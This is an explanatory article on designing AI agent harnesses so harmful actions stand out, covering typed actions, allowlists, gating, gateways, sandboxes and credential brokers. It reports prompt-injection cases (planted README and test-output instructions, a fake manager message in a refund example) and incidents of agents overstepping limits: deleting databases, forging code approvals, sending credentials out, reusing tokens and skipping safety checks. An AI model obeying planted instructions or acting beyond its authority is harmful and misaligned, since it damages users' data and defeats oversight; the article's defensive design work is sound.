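# Restricting the action formats of AI agents so that harmful actions stand out

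## How an AI agent acts, and when a harmful action looks legitimate

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are programs that read files, run commands, search the web or change records in other systems. Programmers now give agents whole jobs, such as repairing a bug or moving a database, and the agent often has the programmer's own access to the machine, so its errors can do serious damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the business PocketOS, along with the backup on the same volume.

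Harmful actions by an AI agent often look like ordinary work, so someone watching the agent may not know to stop them. Programmers delete files, overwrite settings and copy data every day. A general tool such as a command line can leave the same trace for a deletion the user wanted and for one that destroys a colleague's week of work. If designers change the tools to restrict the form an action can take, or what it can reach, a harmful action may no longer look like a harmless one.

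### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the loop below in its developer guide *How tool use works*. The guide doesn't include the check in step 3, which each harness adds in its own way.

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools, with the arguments each one takes.
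2. The model replies. If it needs a tool, the reply contains a tool call, a structured request that gives the tool's name and its arguments.
3. The harness checks the call. In the harness of *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a permission layer sorts every action into allow, ask or deny.
4. If the call passes, ordinary software carries it out.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation as text and sends everything back to the model. The loop returns to step 2 and ends when the model replies without a tool call.

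*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one pass through the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex gives the model a tool named `shell`, which has fields for a command, a working directory and a time limit. In the example, the model calls the tool with `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the harness returns the file's contents as text. One user request can lead to hundreds of such calls.

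Restriction is possible because nothing happens in the world until step 4. Joshi (2026) writes in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that the model's "reply is a request, not a decision". Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, similarly treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other software must validate before running it.

### One request in three action formats

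Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts a case from an internal incident log in which a user told the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the version-control system most programmers use for their code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, while others sit on a remote server the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local branches. How visible such an error is depends on the action format, the form an action must take for the harness to accept it.

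With *free command text*, the agent writes whatever a person could type at a command line. To delete a local branch named `old-login`, it writes `git branch -D old-login`, which the programming site Baeldung confirms never touches the remote copy. To delete the shared remote copy, it writes `git push origin --delete old-login`, which begins with `git push`, the same words programmers use to upload their work many times a day. Linuxize's *How To Delete a Local and Remote Git Branch* gives an older form, `git push origin :old-login`, which has the same effect but doesn't contain the word "delete". A checker therefore has to work out what a command would do before judging it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) points out that an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install software, all with the user's privileges.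 This breadth also makes the format attractive. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) recommends free-form commands while a method is still evolving, provided that someone independently verifies each piece of code the agent generates.

The next step down in freedom is *a tool with free-text arguments*, such as a `delete_branches` tool with two text fields, `location` and `pattern`. Spelling no longer matters, because the checker can see from the tool's name that the call deletes branches, and from `location` whether they are local or remote. But the pattern doesn't show which branches the call would delete. `old-*` might match three abandoned experiments or forty branches, some of them in use. Labelled fields therefore make a call easier to read without limiting what it can do. Many real tools are built this way. In the tool server that GitHub, the code-hosting company,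 offers to agents, `delete_file` has separate fields for the repository, branch and path, and each accepts any string.

A *typed action* limits what the agent can do. The harness could offer `delete_local_branch` with one field that accepts only the names of local branches whose work is already in the main version. No call in this format can delete a shared branch, because no permitted value refers to one. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that enforces such limits by constraining the model's output, token by token, to match the declared fields. In its flight-booking example, the number of passengers must be a whole number from 1 to 10. The setting guarantees only that a call has the right form, so an agent can still book four seats for a family of five.

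GitHub's tool server is even stricter about branches, with repository tools that create and list them but none that deletes them. This protects shared branches only if the agent doesn't also have a command line, where it could type the delete command itself.

### Legitimate look-alikes

A checker is a fixed rule, a model or a person that decides whether to allow, block or flag an action. It bases its decision on a record, which contains the command text and may also include the user's request or facts about the files involved. The record the checker receives for an action *a* is written *r(a)*. A harmful action *h* has a legitimate look-alike if *r(h) = r(b)* for some harmless action *b*. A checker that decides from the record alone has to treat the two actions the same way, so it either stops both, which obstructs honest work, or lets both through.

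The earlier command, `git push origin --delete old-login`, is legitimate if the branch belongs to the user, who has finished with it and asked for its removal, but harmful if it holds a week of a colleague's work that isn't saved anywhere else. The command is identical in both cases, so a checker that reads only commands cannot tell them apart, while one that also looks up who last worked on the branch can. Whether a harmful action looks legitimate therefore depends on what information the checker has as well as on what the agent does.

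Designers can add information to the record of an agent's actions, or they can change the tools so that no legitimate action looks like the harmful one. For example, if agents have a typed action for local clean-up and people delete shared branches themselves, no ordinary task gives an agent a reason to issue a remote deletion, so a checker can raise an alarm at every attempt. The drawback is that users can no longer have an agent delete shared branches for them.

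Adding information to the record that a checker reads can expose the checker to text an attacker wrote. Anthropic's checker for Claude Code therefore reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, which may contain such text. Anthropic concedes that if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the checker cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up.

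Sometimes the fact needed to recognize a harmful action is never recorded. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial-technology startup where agents worked through people's own accounts. The company required approval before a proposed change could enter the main code. During one phase, agent sessions submitted every approval that the paper author's account gave on colleagues' changes, and 71 changes entered the main code with no other approval. The logs looked the same as those of a working two-person control. Even a more capable reader could not have told the difference from those logs, but separate accounts for agents would have shown whether a person or an agent gave each approval.

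A harmful action is harder to spot when the harm depends on the content the agent writes. Bouras and colleagues open with an agent that runs a project's tests and finds an official-looking note in the output that a signing key has changed and must be replaced in `src/auth/keys.py`. An attacker planted the note and supplied the new key, which allows forged logins. The resulting edit looks like a routine change to an ordinary source file. Requiring the agent to name the file in a typed field would not expose the attack, because the harm is in the text the agent writes to the file.

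### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's post lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An agent could delete a shared branch for any of these reasons.

An *overeager action* is one meant to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorized. For example, an agent that knows the user wants a tidy repository might treat the team's branches as clutter without asking. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) distinguishes this from scheming and sabotage, in which a model works toward goals that diverge from the user's. Qu and colleagues define an overeager action more formally as one that the request does not explicitly or implicitly authorize, and that either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location. In their example, a user asks for a folder of five files to be tidied, and three of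 four agent products delete the only copy of the company's production credentials along with the rubbish.

Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on the test. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behavior in 19.51% of runs on harmless requests, across four agent products and five models, but it kept only scenarios that distinguished cautious agents from reckless ones. Lim and Neo extended real coding sessions, and about seven in ten of those extensions were scored at the lowest possible level of overreach. The behavior is common when the temptation is strong and much rarer in ordinary work.

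An *honest mistake* starts from a wrong belief about the facts. For example, the agent may think a branch is its own when it belongs to someone else.

In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A project's README file might include an instruction for any AI system to remove all remote branches, which the agent obeys as if the user had written it. In a similar case from Dehghantanha, a user asks the agent to set up a popular project, and a line planted in the README leads the agent to download and run an attacker's program.

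The last cause is a *misaligned model*, which pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent might delete a branch because a colleague's tests on it would reveal a fault in the agent's earlier work. Anthropic wrote in the post that it was not seeing this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

In all four cases the harness receives the same tool call, so a rule about tool calls can stop the deletion whatever the model's reason for requesting it. Bouras and colleagues build on this point. Their harness does not prevent a model from following a planted instruction, but it blocks the resulting call if the agent lacks permission for it. Defenses that train a model to distrust planted text do nothing about an honest mistake. A limit on actions also works better against some causes than others. A refusal may well end an honest mistake, but an attacker, or a model with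 its own goal, has a reason to look for a permitted action with the same effect. An overeager agent may also look for one in order to finish the job.

### Terms for limits and checks

A *blocklist* permits every action it doesn't name, so one that forbids `git push --delete` lets the older spelling through until somebody thinks to add it. An *allowlist* permits only the actions it names. An allowlist of harmless Git commands stops both spellings, but also many useful commands that nobody thought to include. Joshi describes this tradeoff for harnesses that ask the user to approve unlisted commands: a small list of permitted forms means more approval requests, and a list of unsafe forms lets new syntax run by default. Allowlists can also cover whole tools. GitHub (2025) lets whoever configures its server enable individual tools by name.

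A *sandbox* is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and privileges a program can reach. According to Joshi, a sandbox that wraps each command checks paths and operations but cannot detect the intent behind them. If it lets Git contact the shared server to upload changes, it will generally also let Git contact that server to delete them. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the `shell` tool that comes with Codex, so tools from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

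*Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. An agent cleaning up local branches needs no credential for the shared server, and without one, any attempt to delete something there fails, however the agent writes the command. Available permissions are often too coarse to follow the rule closely. GitHub's documentation lists the same scope of access, `repo`, for the tool that lists branches and the tool that deletes a file, so a credential that lets an agent list branches also lets it delete files.

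At a *permission prompt*, the harness pauses, shows the user the action and waits for a yes or no. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic reports that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Two numbers describe how well a checker works. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags, and its *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. A checker that stops 20 of 1,000 harmless actions and lets through 3 of 10 harmful ones has a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 30%. When a harmful action and a legitimate one produce the same record, blocking or flagging that record adds to the false-alarm rate, and letting it through adds to the miss rate.

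### Three views of where the limit belongs

Designers disagree about how to keep an agent from deleting shared branches in response to a vague request. Some would give the agent a few typed actions and no command line, so that it either can't express a remote deletion or can only do so conspicuously. Others would leave the format alone and use sandboxes and narrow credentials to limit what any action can affect. Still others would keep general-purpose tools because of the work they make possible, and have a checker examine every action before it runs. These designers disagree about how much restricting formats helps detect harmful actions, how much harm an agent can still do through permitted actions, how much less work agents finish under such limits, and whether agents and users find ways around the restrictions.

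## The case for a small set of typed actions

Supporters of typed actions want to give the agent a language too small to express most harmful actions. The checker would then read a short form instead of a program, and would not have to predict what a free-text command would do.

### Input as a formal language

The argument predates AI agents and comes from language-theoretic security, or LangSec, which tries to explain why attackers keep breaking into software that reads data from the internet. Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began to formalize LangSec in 2009, and later developed it with Sergey Bratus and others. The project's home page, *The View from the Tower of Babel*, attributes the problem to input checks that programmers improvise and scatter through their code.

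A *formal language* is a set of strings with exact rules for membership. A *recognizer* is a program that accepts the strings in the set and rejects all others. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, December 2011) advises designers to define a program's valid input as a formal language and to keep that language as simple as the job allows. A page of LangSec slogans adds that a program should check the whole input before acting on any of it ("Full recognition before processing!"). A program that acts on the first half of a message before checking the second half may have to stop partway through an action it should not have started.

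Simplicity matters because no program can answer some questions correctly for every input. For example, a checker might be meant to determine whether running any given program would delete a shared branch. For any program *P* that has nothing to do with branches, we can write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes a shared branch. The new program deletes the branch exactly when *P* finishes, so a checker that was always right could also be used to determine whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every *P*, so the checker cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*.

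The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program. A checker can still recognize particular commands, such as `git push origin --delete old-login`, but it will miss harmful programs that it doesn't recognize. It could instead refuse whatever it cannot analyze, though it will then refuse a good deal of harmless code.

Sassaman and colleagues illustrate the remedy with SQL, the standard language for database queries. Attackers often insert their own commands into a query through a web form, and programmers often try to filter these out with text patterns. Such patterns are too weak to recognize SQL, which can express any computation now that it includes recursive queries. Sassaman and colleagues recommend identifying the small part of SQL that a given application needs and generating a recognizer for only that part. They treat computing power as a privilege that designers should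 grant as sparingly as access to files.

LangSec also requires that the sender and receiver of a message interpret it the same way. Sassaman and colleagues describe a website certificate that listed several names. The security library OpenSSL read only the first name, while the browser Firefox accepted the certificate for any site. A checker and a command line can also interpret a command differently, in which case the checker has approved something other than what runs.

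### From parsers to agents

A tool call is input to the harness from a model that an attacker may have influenced. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono therefore class both structured outputs and tool use as LangSec problems.

A typed action makes recognition easy. If an action has *k* fields and field *i* accepts only values from a set *Dᵢ*, the permitted calls are

*A = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₖ*.

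A call belongs to *A* exactly when each value belongs to the corresponding set, so the checker runs *k* small tests and always finishes. When every set is finite, a designer can also count the permitted calls and reason about all of them in advance.

A typed wrapper around a free-text command provides none of this, because a format is only as restrictive as its most powerful field. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), the harness requires every model reply to match a strict pattern with length limits, then parses it into a typed action whose main field holds shell code. The wrapper is easy to recognize, but the effect of the code is as hard to predict as before.

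### Choosing from a fixed menu

The strictest design for agents is the *action-selector pattern*, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares to a "switch" statement in a program. The model reads the user's request and picks one of several predefined calls. Software carries out the call and never returns the result to the model. A customer-service agent, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password.

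Text planted in a file or web page has no effect on such an agent because the model never receives it, but for the same reason the agent can't use anything it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that tidies a user's files on request, for instance by moving every tax document to one folder. With a command line, the assistant can do all of this but can also delete many files by accident. With a fixed menu, it is immune to planted instructions, but whoever designs the menu has to do most of the work, and the assistant mostly loses the fuzzy searching that made a language model useful.

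Typed *results* restore some of that ability. In another of their designs, a separate model with no tools reads each file and may answer only yes or no to a question such as whether the file is an invoice. At worst, an instruction planted in a file can get that file misclassified. More permissive patterns let the agent commit to a plan, or to a whole program as in the system CaMeL, before it reads anything untrusted.

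*Structured intents* offer more choice than a menu of finished commands. The model picks an operation and fills in its arguments, and ordinary software builds the command. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, designed such a system for security teams, whose agents read logs that attackers partly write. The model may choose from six intents:

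- block an internet address
- stop a process
- quarantine a file
- delete a file
- disable a user
- run a script from a template that the system's manager supplies

Before sending any command, the manager checks that the intent is on the list, that each argument has the right form, and that the finished command uses an approved program and contains no suspicious characters. An attacker who takes over the model can still influence which intent it picks and which target it names, and so could cause the wrong address to be blocked. The paper's headline result, a rise from 25.0% to 94.5% in the share of planted instructions caught, comes from a separate filter that screens text before the model sees it. The evidence for the six intents is a red-team exercise in which the checks stopped the model's two observed errors, imprecise targets and drift from the intended action.

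*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the idea to a computer's files and commands and tests it on 313 cases. Each intent names an operation from a closed list and gives typed arguments and absolute paths, which spell out a file's full location. A relative path such as `notes.txt` refers to different files depending on the folder the program is working in, so two records with the same text could have different effects. Jing also ties each approval to the exact bytes that will run and lets it work only once. In the first version, the approval covered a description of the action, so the file could change before it ran.

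### Hiding tools until the task needs them

A fixed list can still be long, and an agent that only has to summarize an email has no use for a tool that sends one. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose *risk-aware causal gating*, in which the harness decides at every step which tools the model can see. Each tool has a risk level, a set *R* of facts that it needs in order to run, and a set *α* of facts that authorize its use. The harness keeps a set *s* of facts established so far. It shows a risky tool only if the tool lies on the chosen route to the user's goal and

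*R ⊆ s* and *α ⊆ s*.

In their example, a user asks the agent to send a reply to Dana's email about the budget. At first the agent can search for the email and read it, but `send_email` stays hidden because the fact `recipient_confirmed` is missing. Reading the email sets that fact from verified sender data, never from the body of the message. The agent then writes a draft, and `send_email` appears only after that. If the user had asked for a summary instead, `send_email` would never have appeared.

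The harness chooses the route with the lowest total of steps plus a penalty for risk. The penalty is *λ* times 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool, and the operator sets *λ*. If *λ* is too small, the harness picks a short route through a dangerous tool, then hides that tool because nothing has authorized it, and the task stalls. At *λ* = 0.5 the agent finished 89% of tasks, and at the default of 2 it finished all of them.

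Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method with 100 simulated tools and a scripted agent that obeyed every planted instruction it could. With all tools visible, 26 risky ones were available at each step and every attack succeeded. With gating, the average fell to 0.18 and no attack succeeded. Attacks also failed on all seven commercial and open models, while a filter that ignored risk let through a quarter of the attacks. The zero success rate follows from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the harness doesn't offer. The models still finished every task that required a risky tool, which is a more informative result.

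The protection depends on where the authorizing facts come from. If a planted message can set `recipient_confirmed`, the defense fails, as the paper acknowledges. Some of its own gates look loose. In the benchmark, reading an email is enough to set `deletion_approved` for it, though a user who asks to have a message read hasn't agreed to have it deleted. Gating also doesn't restrict a tool's arguments, so once the sending tool is available, the agent can send to the wrong address.

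### A permission for each request

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, address the arguments. In their system an agent has no standing permission to use a tool. It has to request one for each call, and a policy engine outside the model grants the request only if it passes seven checks in order:

1. The system has not already confined the agent to a sandbox.
2. The tool is in the catalog.
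3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source.
4. The policy allows the purpose that the model declares for the call.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds any permission that this one requires, such as permission to read the balance before sending money.
7. The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds.

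If all seven succeed, the engine issues a signed token for that action. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A separate gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the bank.

The third check provides much of the protection. If a transaction record contained a planted instruction to pay an attacker, the payment would be well formed and its declared purpose acceptable, but the engine would block it because the attacker's account appears only in the untrusted record. The engine would allow a payment to someone the user named. The fourth check is weaker because the model declares its own purpose, but it does stop the agent from using a token issued for one purpose for another.

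*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related system that first records what the user has authorized. A model turns the request into a typed "intent contract" listing the action and details such as the expected recipients, paths and dates, and software then decides on each argument of each call separately. The system resolves phrases such as "my manager" using a directory of 77 aliases maintained by hand. If a phrase isn't in the directory, the system blocks the call or asks the user.

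AgentCap's results come from two public collections of prompt injections. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel and office work, and 949 versions of them with an attack added. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
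| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 69.92% |

Without an attack, the system lowered task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either produced a misleading text reply, which no check on tool calls would catch, or exploited an argument or data field the policy left unprotected. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy after reading the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own user tasks, and froze it before the runs. An agent in daily use would meet requests its policy's author had never seen. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapt to the policy.

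The trust score can make such a system severe. An agent starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, whether the cause is an honest mistake or an attack, and each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The banking policy requires 0.8 for sending money, so a single refusal, which takes the agent to 0.56, would bar it from payments until it had produced 79 normal results.

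### Rules at a gateway

All of these checks fail if the agent can reach the tool by another route. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), therefore wants a single opening between the agent and everything else. The cloud environment he describes blocks all of the agent's network traffic except to a gateway. The gateway holds the tools and applies the rules, so a planted instruction cannot switch the rules off.

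The AWS gateway takes rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A short one for refunds, modeled on Brooker's, could read:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"refund_order",
  resource == Gateway::"support"
)
when { context.input.amount_cents <= 20000 };
```

The first three conditions restrict who may act, what they may do and where. The last requires the amount in the tool call to be $200 or less. The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, an arrangement known as *default deny*, so the agent can't delete orders without a rule that allows it. This rule doesn't limit the refund to what the customer paid or prevent a second refund on the same order. Brooker gives both as examples of limits that a gateway should enforce.

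AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* warns that teams often check the values users type but not those the model generates, because they assume a model can't produce malformed ones. It recommends alarms for bursts of refused or malformed tool calls, and treats limits on the number of calls as a security measure as well as a way to save money.

### A refund tool in full

Suppose an online shop's support agent has three tools. One lists the orders of the customer who is signed in, one passes a case to a member of staff, and one pays refunds. The refund tool has this schema:

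```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_number": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"},
      "amount_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20000},
      "reason": {"enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong_item"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_number", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
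  }
}
```

The schema has no field for a recipient. The money always goes back to the card that paid for the order. When the agent calls the tool, the shop's software proceeds as follows:

1. The gateway reads the whole call and rejects an unknown tool, a missing or extra field, or a value outside its limits.
2. It applies the Cedar rule, which repeats the $200 cap in case someone loosens the schema by mistake.
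3. It looks up the order and confirms that it belongs to the signed-in customer. The customer's identity comes from the login, never from the model.
4. It confirms that the amount is no more than the customer paid and that the order has had no earlier refund.
5. It issues a permission for this exact call, valid once and for 30 seconds.
6. The payment service verifies the permission, repeats step 4 and pays, all in one database transaction. Without the repetition, two calls sent at the same moment could both succeed.

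A customer reports that a $64 lamp arrived broken, and the agent makes a valid call:

```json
{"order_number": "48120377", "amount_cents": 6400, "reason": "damaged"}
```

The gateway would accept 19,200 different calls for this order, one for each combination of 6,400 amounts and three reasons. Each call would return between one cent and $64 to the same card.

The customer then pastes in a message, supposedly from the shop's manager, which tells the agent to refund another order as well. The agent obeys:

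```json
{"order_number": "48120912", "amount_cents": 15000, "reason": "late"}
```

The form is correct and the amount is under the cap, but the order belongs to someone else, so the gateway refuses the call at step 3. The log now has two entries:

| Time | Customer | Order | Amount | Reason given | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | C-5510 | 48120377 | $64.00 | damaged | Paid |
| 14:02:40 | C-5510 | 48120912 | $150.00 | late | Refused at step 3: order belongs to another customer |

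Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao recommend that the branch of code that makes each decision also write its log entry, so that no decision can be missing from the log or recorded incorrectly.

The agent can no longer send money to an account the attacker chooses, because the call has no field for an account number. It also can't delete orders or email the customer list, because it has no tool for either. These guarantees depend on the gateway having no bugs and the agent having no way to bypass it.

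The agent can still try to refund a stranger's order, or the same order twice, but these attempts stand out. It normally takes order numbers from a list of the customer's own orders, so the main innocent explanation for a refused call is that the customer mistyped a number. A run of refusals justifies an alarm, though a single one may mean little. The shop would lose some warnings if it enforced the schema's list of fields while the model was writing, as Anthropic's strict setting does. The model then couldn't add a field for a bank account, so a hijacked agent's attempt to do so would never reach the log. A shop that wants to notice hijacked agents therefore has a reason to let malformed calls reach the gateway and fail there.

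Other harms still look normal. A customer may lie about the lamp, or an overeager agent may pay a refund when the customer only wanted a replacement. In both cases the record is identical to that of a proper refund, *r(h) = r(b)*, so restricting these three fields further would not distinguish the harmful refund from a proper one. Fifty accounts that each claim one broken lamp would also look normal unless the shop watches the totals.

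### Allowlists for ordinary software

Security teams have long used fixed lists of permitted programs, a practice now usually called allowlisting. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) gives the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) advice on it. Unlike antivirus software, which works from a blocklist of known malicious programs, an allowlist can also stop malicious software that nobody has seen before.

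The guide shows that how a list identifies programs matters as much as the list's length. A list of filenames is easy to maintain but weak, because an attacker can give a malicious file a trusted name. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies one exact version, so each update requires a new entry. Designers of typed actions face a similar choice. Permitting `refund_order` with any arguments is like listing a filename, while permitting only one exact call is like listing a hash. An entry can also permit more than it appears to, for example when an approved program can itself run scripts.

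Sedgewick and colleagues advise organizations to start in *audit mode*, which lets every program run and records what the allowlist would have blocked. They recommend allowlists most strongly for high-risk machines and consider them most practical for centrally managed computers that run the same programs from day to day. They generally consider them infeasible for home and small-office computers without central management. Organizations also need staff to maintain the list, although they can designate trusted updaters, such as patching software, whose files are added automatically. By these standards, a fixed list is a good fit for a refund agent but a poor one for a programmer's personal assistant.

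### The objection that real work is too varied

Critics of typed actions object that people want agents precisely for work that nobody can list in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a fixed list rules out an agent for arbitrary tasks. But they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can do useful work safely. Many businesses need an agent for one job, and a shop loses little if its refund agent can't write software. Yet of the ten applications they examine, they consider the action-selector pattern for only two, the file assistant and the customer-service agent, because the others need agents that do more with what they read.

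Supporters also point out that a list needn't be short, and that one person needn't think of every entry. Gating can show the agent a few tools at a time from a catalog of 100. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes how to learn a closed vocabulary for messages between agents. A model identifies the fields used in harmless conversations and the values each field takes, and an ordinary program then enforces the result. This reduces the risk of omitting a legitimate need, provided that the sample contains it and really is harmless. The NIST guide gives a similar warning to organizations that build an allowlist by scanning a computer, since any malware already on the machine would end up on the list.

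A list can also grow while the agent is working. *CBCL* (2026) presents a language for communication between agents that follows LangSec's principles but still lets the agents extend it while they run. If a request is still outside the list, the shop's agent can pass it to a member of staff, who has broader tools. The designers can then use the log of refusals and referrals to see which action to add next.

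Programming is the hardest case for this reply, because the job is to write and run new code, and no schema can list the programs in advance. Supporters can still divide the work by giving the agent a command line inside a closed workspace, where it edits and tests code freely, and typed actions for any step that affects the outside world, such as uploading changes or deleting a shared branch. A remote deletion would then be easy to notice, but only if the command line cannot reach the shared server.

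## The case for limiting what any action can reach

Some designers base the whole defense on the closed workspace. They care less about how an agent words an action than about its effect, so they put the limits in the operating system, the network and the credentials.

An allowlist of servers, folders and credentials doesn't have to anticipate every way an agent could write the same action. For example, the two Git commands for deleting a remote branch look different, but both send the server the same instruction, which replaces the identifier of the branch's latest commit with zeros. An agent could also put either command in a script, or write a program that sends the instruction itself. All of these variants need the same server and the same permission.

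### One effect, many commands

A harness that checks only tool calls can miss what happens after a tool starts. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier, where the tool call shows only a request to run the script. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a malicious tool named `validate_patch` that checks a patch, as described, but also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords. The call and its output both look normal, and typed arguments would not help because the harm is in the tool's own code.

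Both actions become visible at the level of the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can open a file, contact a server or start another program only through a request to the kernel, known as a *system call*. Scripts, commands and compiled tools all delete files this way, so a limit on system calls covers all three.

A limit on what an action can reach works whatever the reason for the action, as does a rule about tool calls. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt's routine steps hid an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. A checker that compares actions with the user's wishes would have found no mismatch, since the instruction came from the user. Blocking the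 outgoing request, or access to the folder with the credentials, would still have kept them from being sent.

### How the four main limits work

*Outbound traffic through a proxy.* A proxy is a program that makes network requests for other programs. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command line for agents that uses one, and Claude Code's sandbox has a similar arrangement:

1. The sandbox starts each command without a network connection. The only way out is a local channel to the proxy.
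2. A program in the sandbox asks the proxy for a host, such as `pypi.org`, which distributes Python packages.
3. The proxy looks up the host in its allowlist and either connects or refuses.
4. A stricter proxy also decrypts the request and checks its full address, its type and its contents.

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the proxy built into Claude Code stops at step 3. The list can also have a middle category. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes a policy that permits expected hosts, blocks unwanted ones such as the text-sharing site `pastebin.com`, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

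*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how Codex limits what commands can change on Linux. The sandbox makes the whole file system read-only for the command, then lays a few writable folders over it. A command that tries to change anything else gets an error from the kernel. Claude Code also confines writing to the project folder by default, but lets commands read almost the whole computer. Anthropic therefore warns that file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent could send out the keys it reads, and without file limits, it could alter system files to regain network access.

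To run an agent with dropped privileges, the launcher gives up administrator rights, configures the kernel not to restore them, and then starts the agent's command. Every process the command starts inherits the same restrictions, so the agent can't escape them by launching another program. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) relies on this inheritance in Boundary-Bench, its test of how agents work under such limits.

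*Credentials held by a broker.* An agent that uses a password doesn't need to possess it. In *Airlock* (2026), a supervisor outside the agent's environment adds the real credential to a request only after checking it against the user's policy. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, an agent that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, uses single-use stand-ins:

1. Git asks for a login in its usual way and receives a handle, a string that is worthless by itself.
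2. Git sends its request to the proxy with the handle attached.
3. The proxy checks that the handle is unused and belongs to the current tool call, this destination and this operation.
4. The proxy swaps the handle for a short-lived credential and forwards the request.

The handle then expires. The real credential never enters the agent's files, its memory or the text the model reads, so a hijacked agent can't leak it. The checks also narrow the agent's access, so a handle for one repository doesn't work for another, even though both are on `github.com`.

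### Azure SRE Agent: moving control into the runtime

Microsoft arrived at this design after its first version misbehaved. That version ran the harness and the model's code on the same machine that held the credentials. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes four incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

| What the agent did | What Microsoft changed |
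|---|---|
| When its GitHub token expired, it prompted a researcher to complete a login, then stored the new tokens for reuse | Moved the harness and all platform credentials out of the agent's reach, and introduced handles |
| Lacking a tool to read a screenshot, it uploaded the test image to a free public service | Blocked outbound traffic by default |
| It found a customer's credential in a repository and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it | Began an internal pilot of a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them |
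| It shut down a virtual machine after three of five required safety checks, because a past case had turned out to be safe | Required human approval for every change, and began building a guard that scores each action's risk |

The agent's code now runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, where the agent can install packages and start programs freely. The system that sets the agent's limits runs elsewhere, and the agent can neither read nor change it. The user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials the agent can use, so a person with few rights can't use the agent to get a colleague's access.
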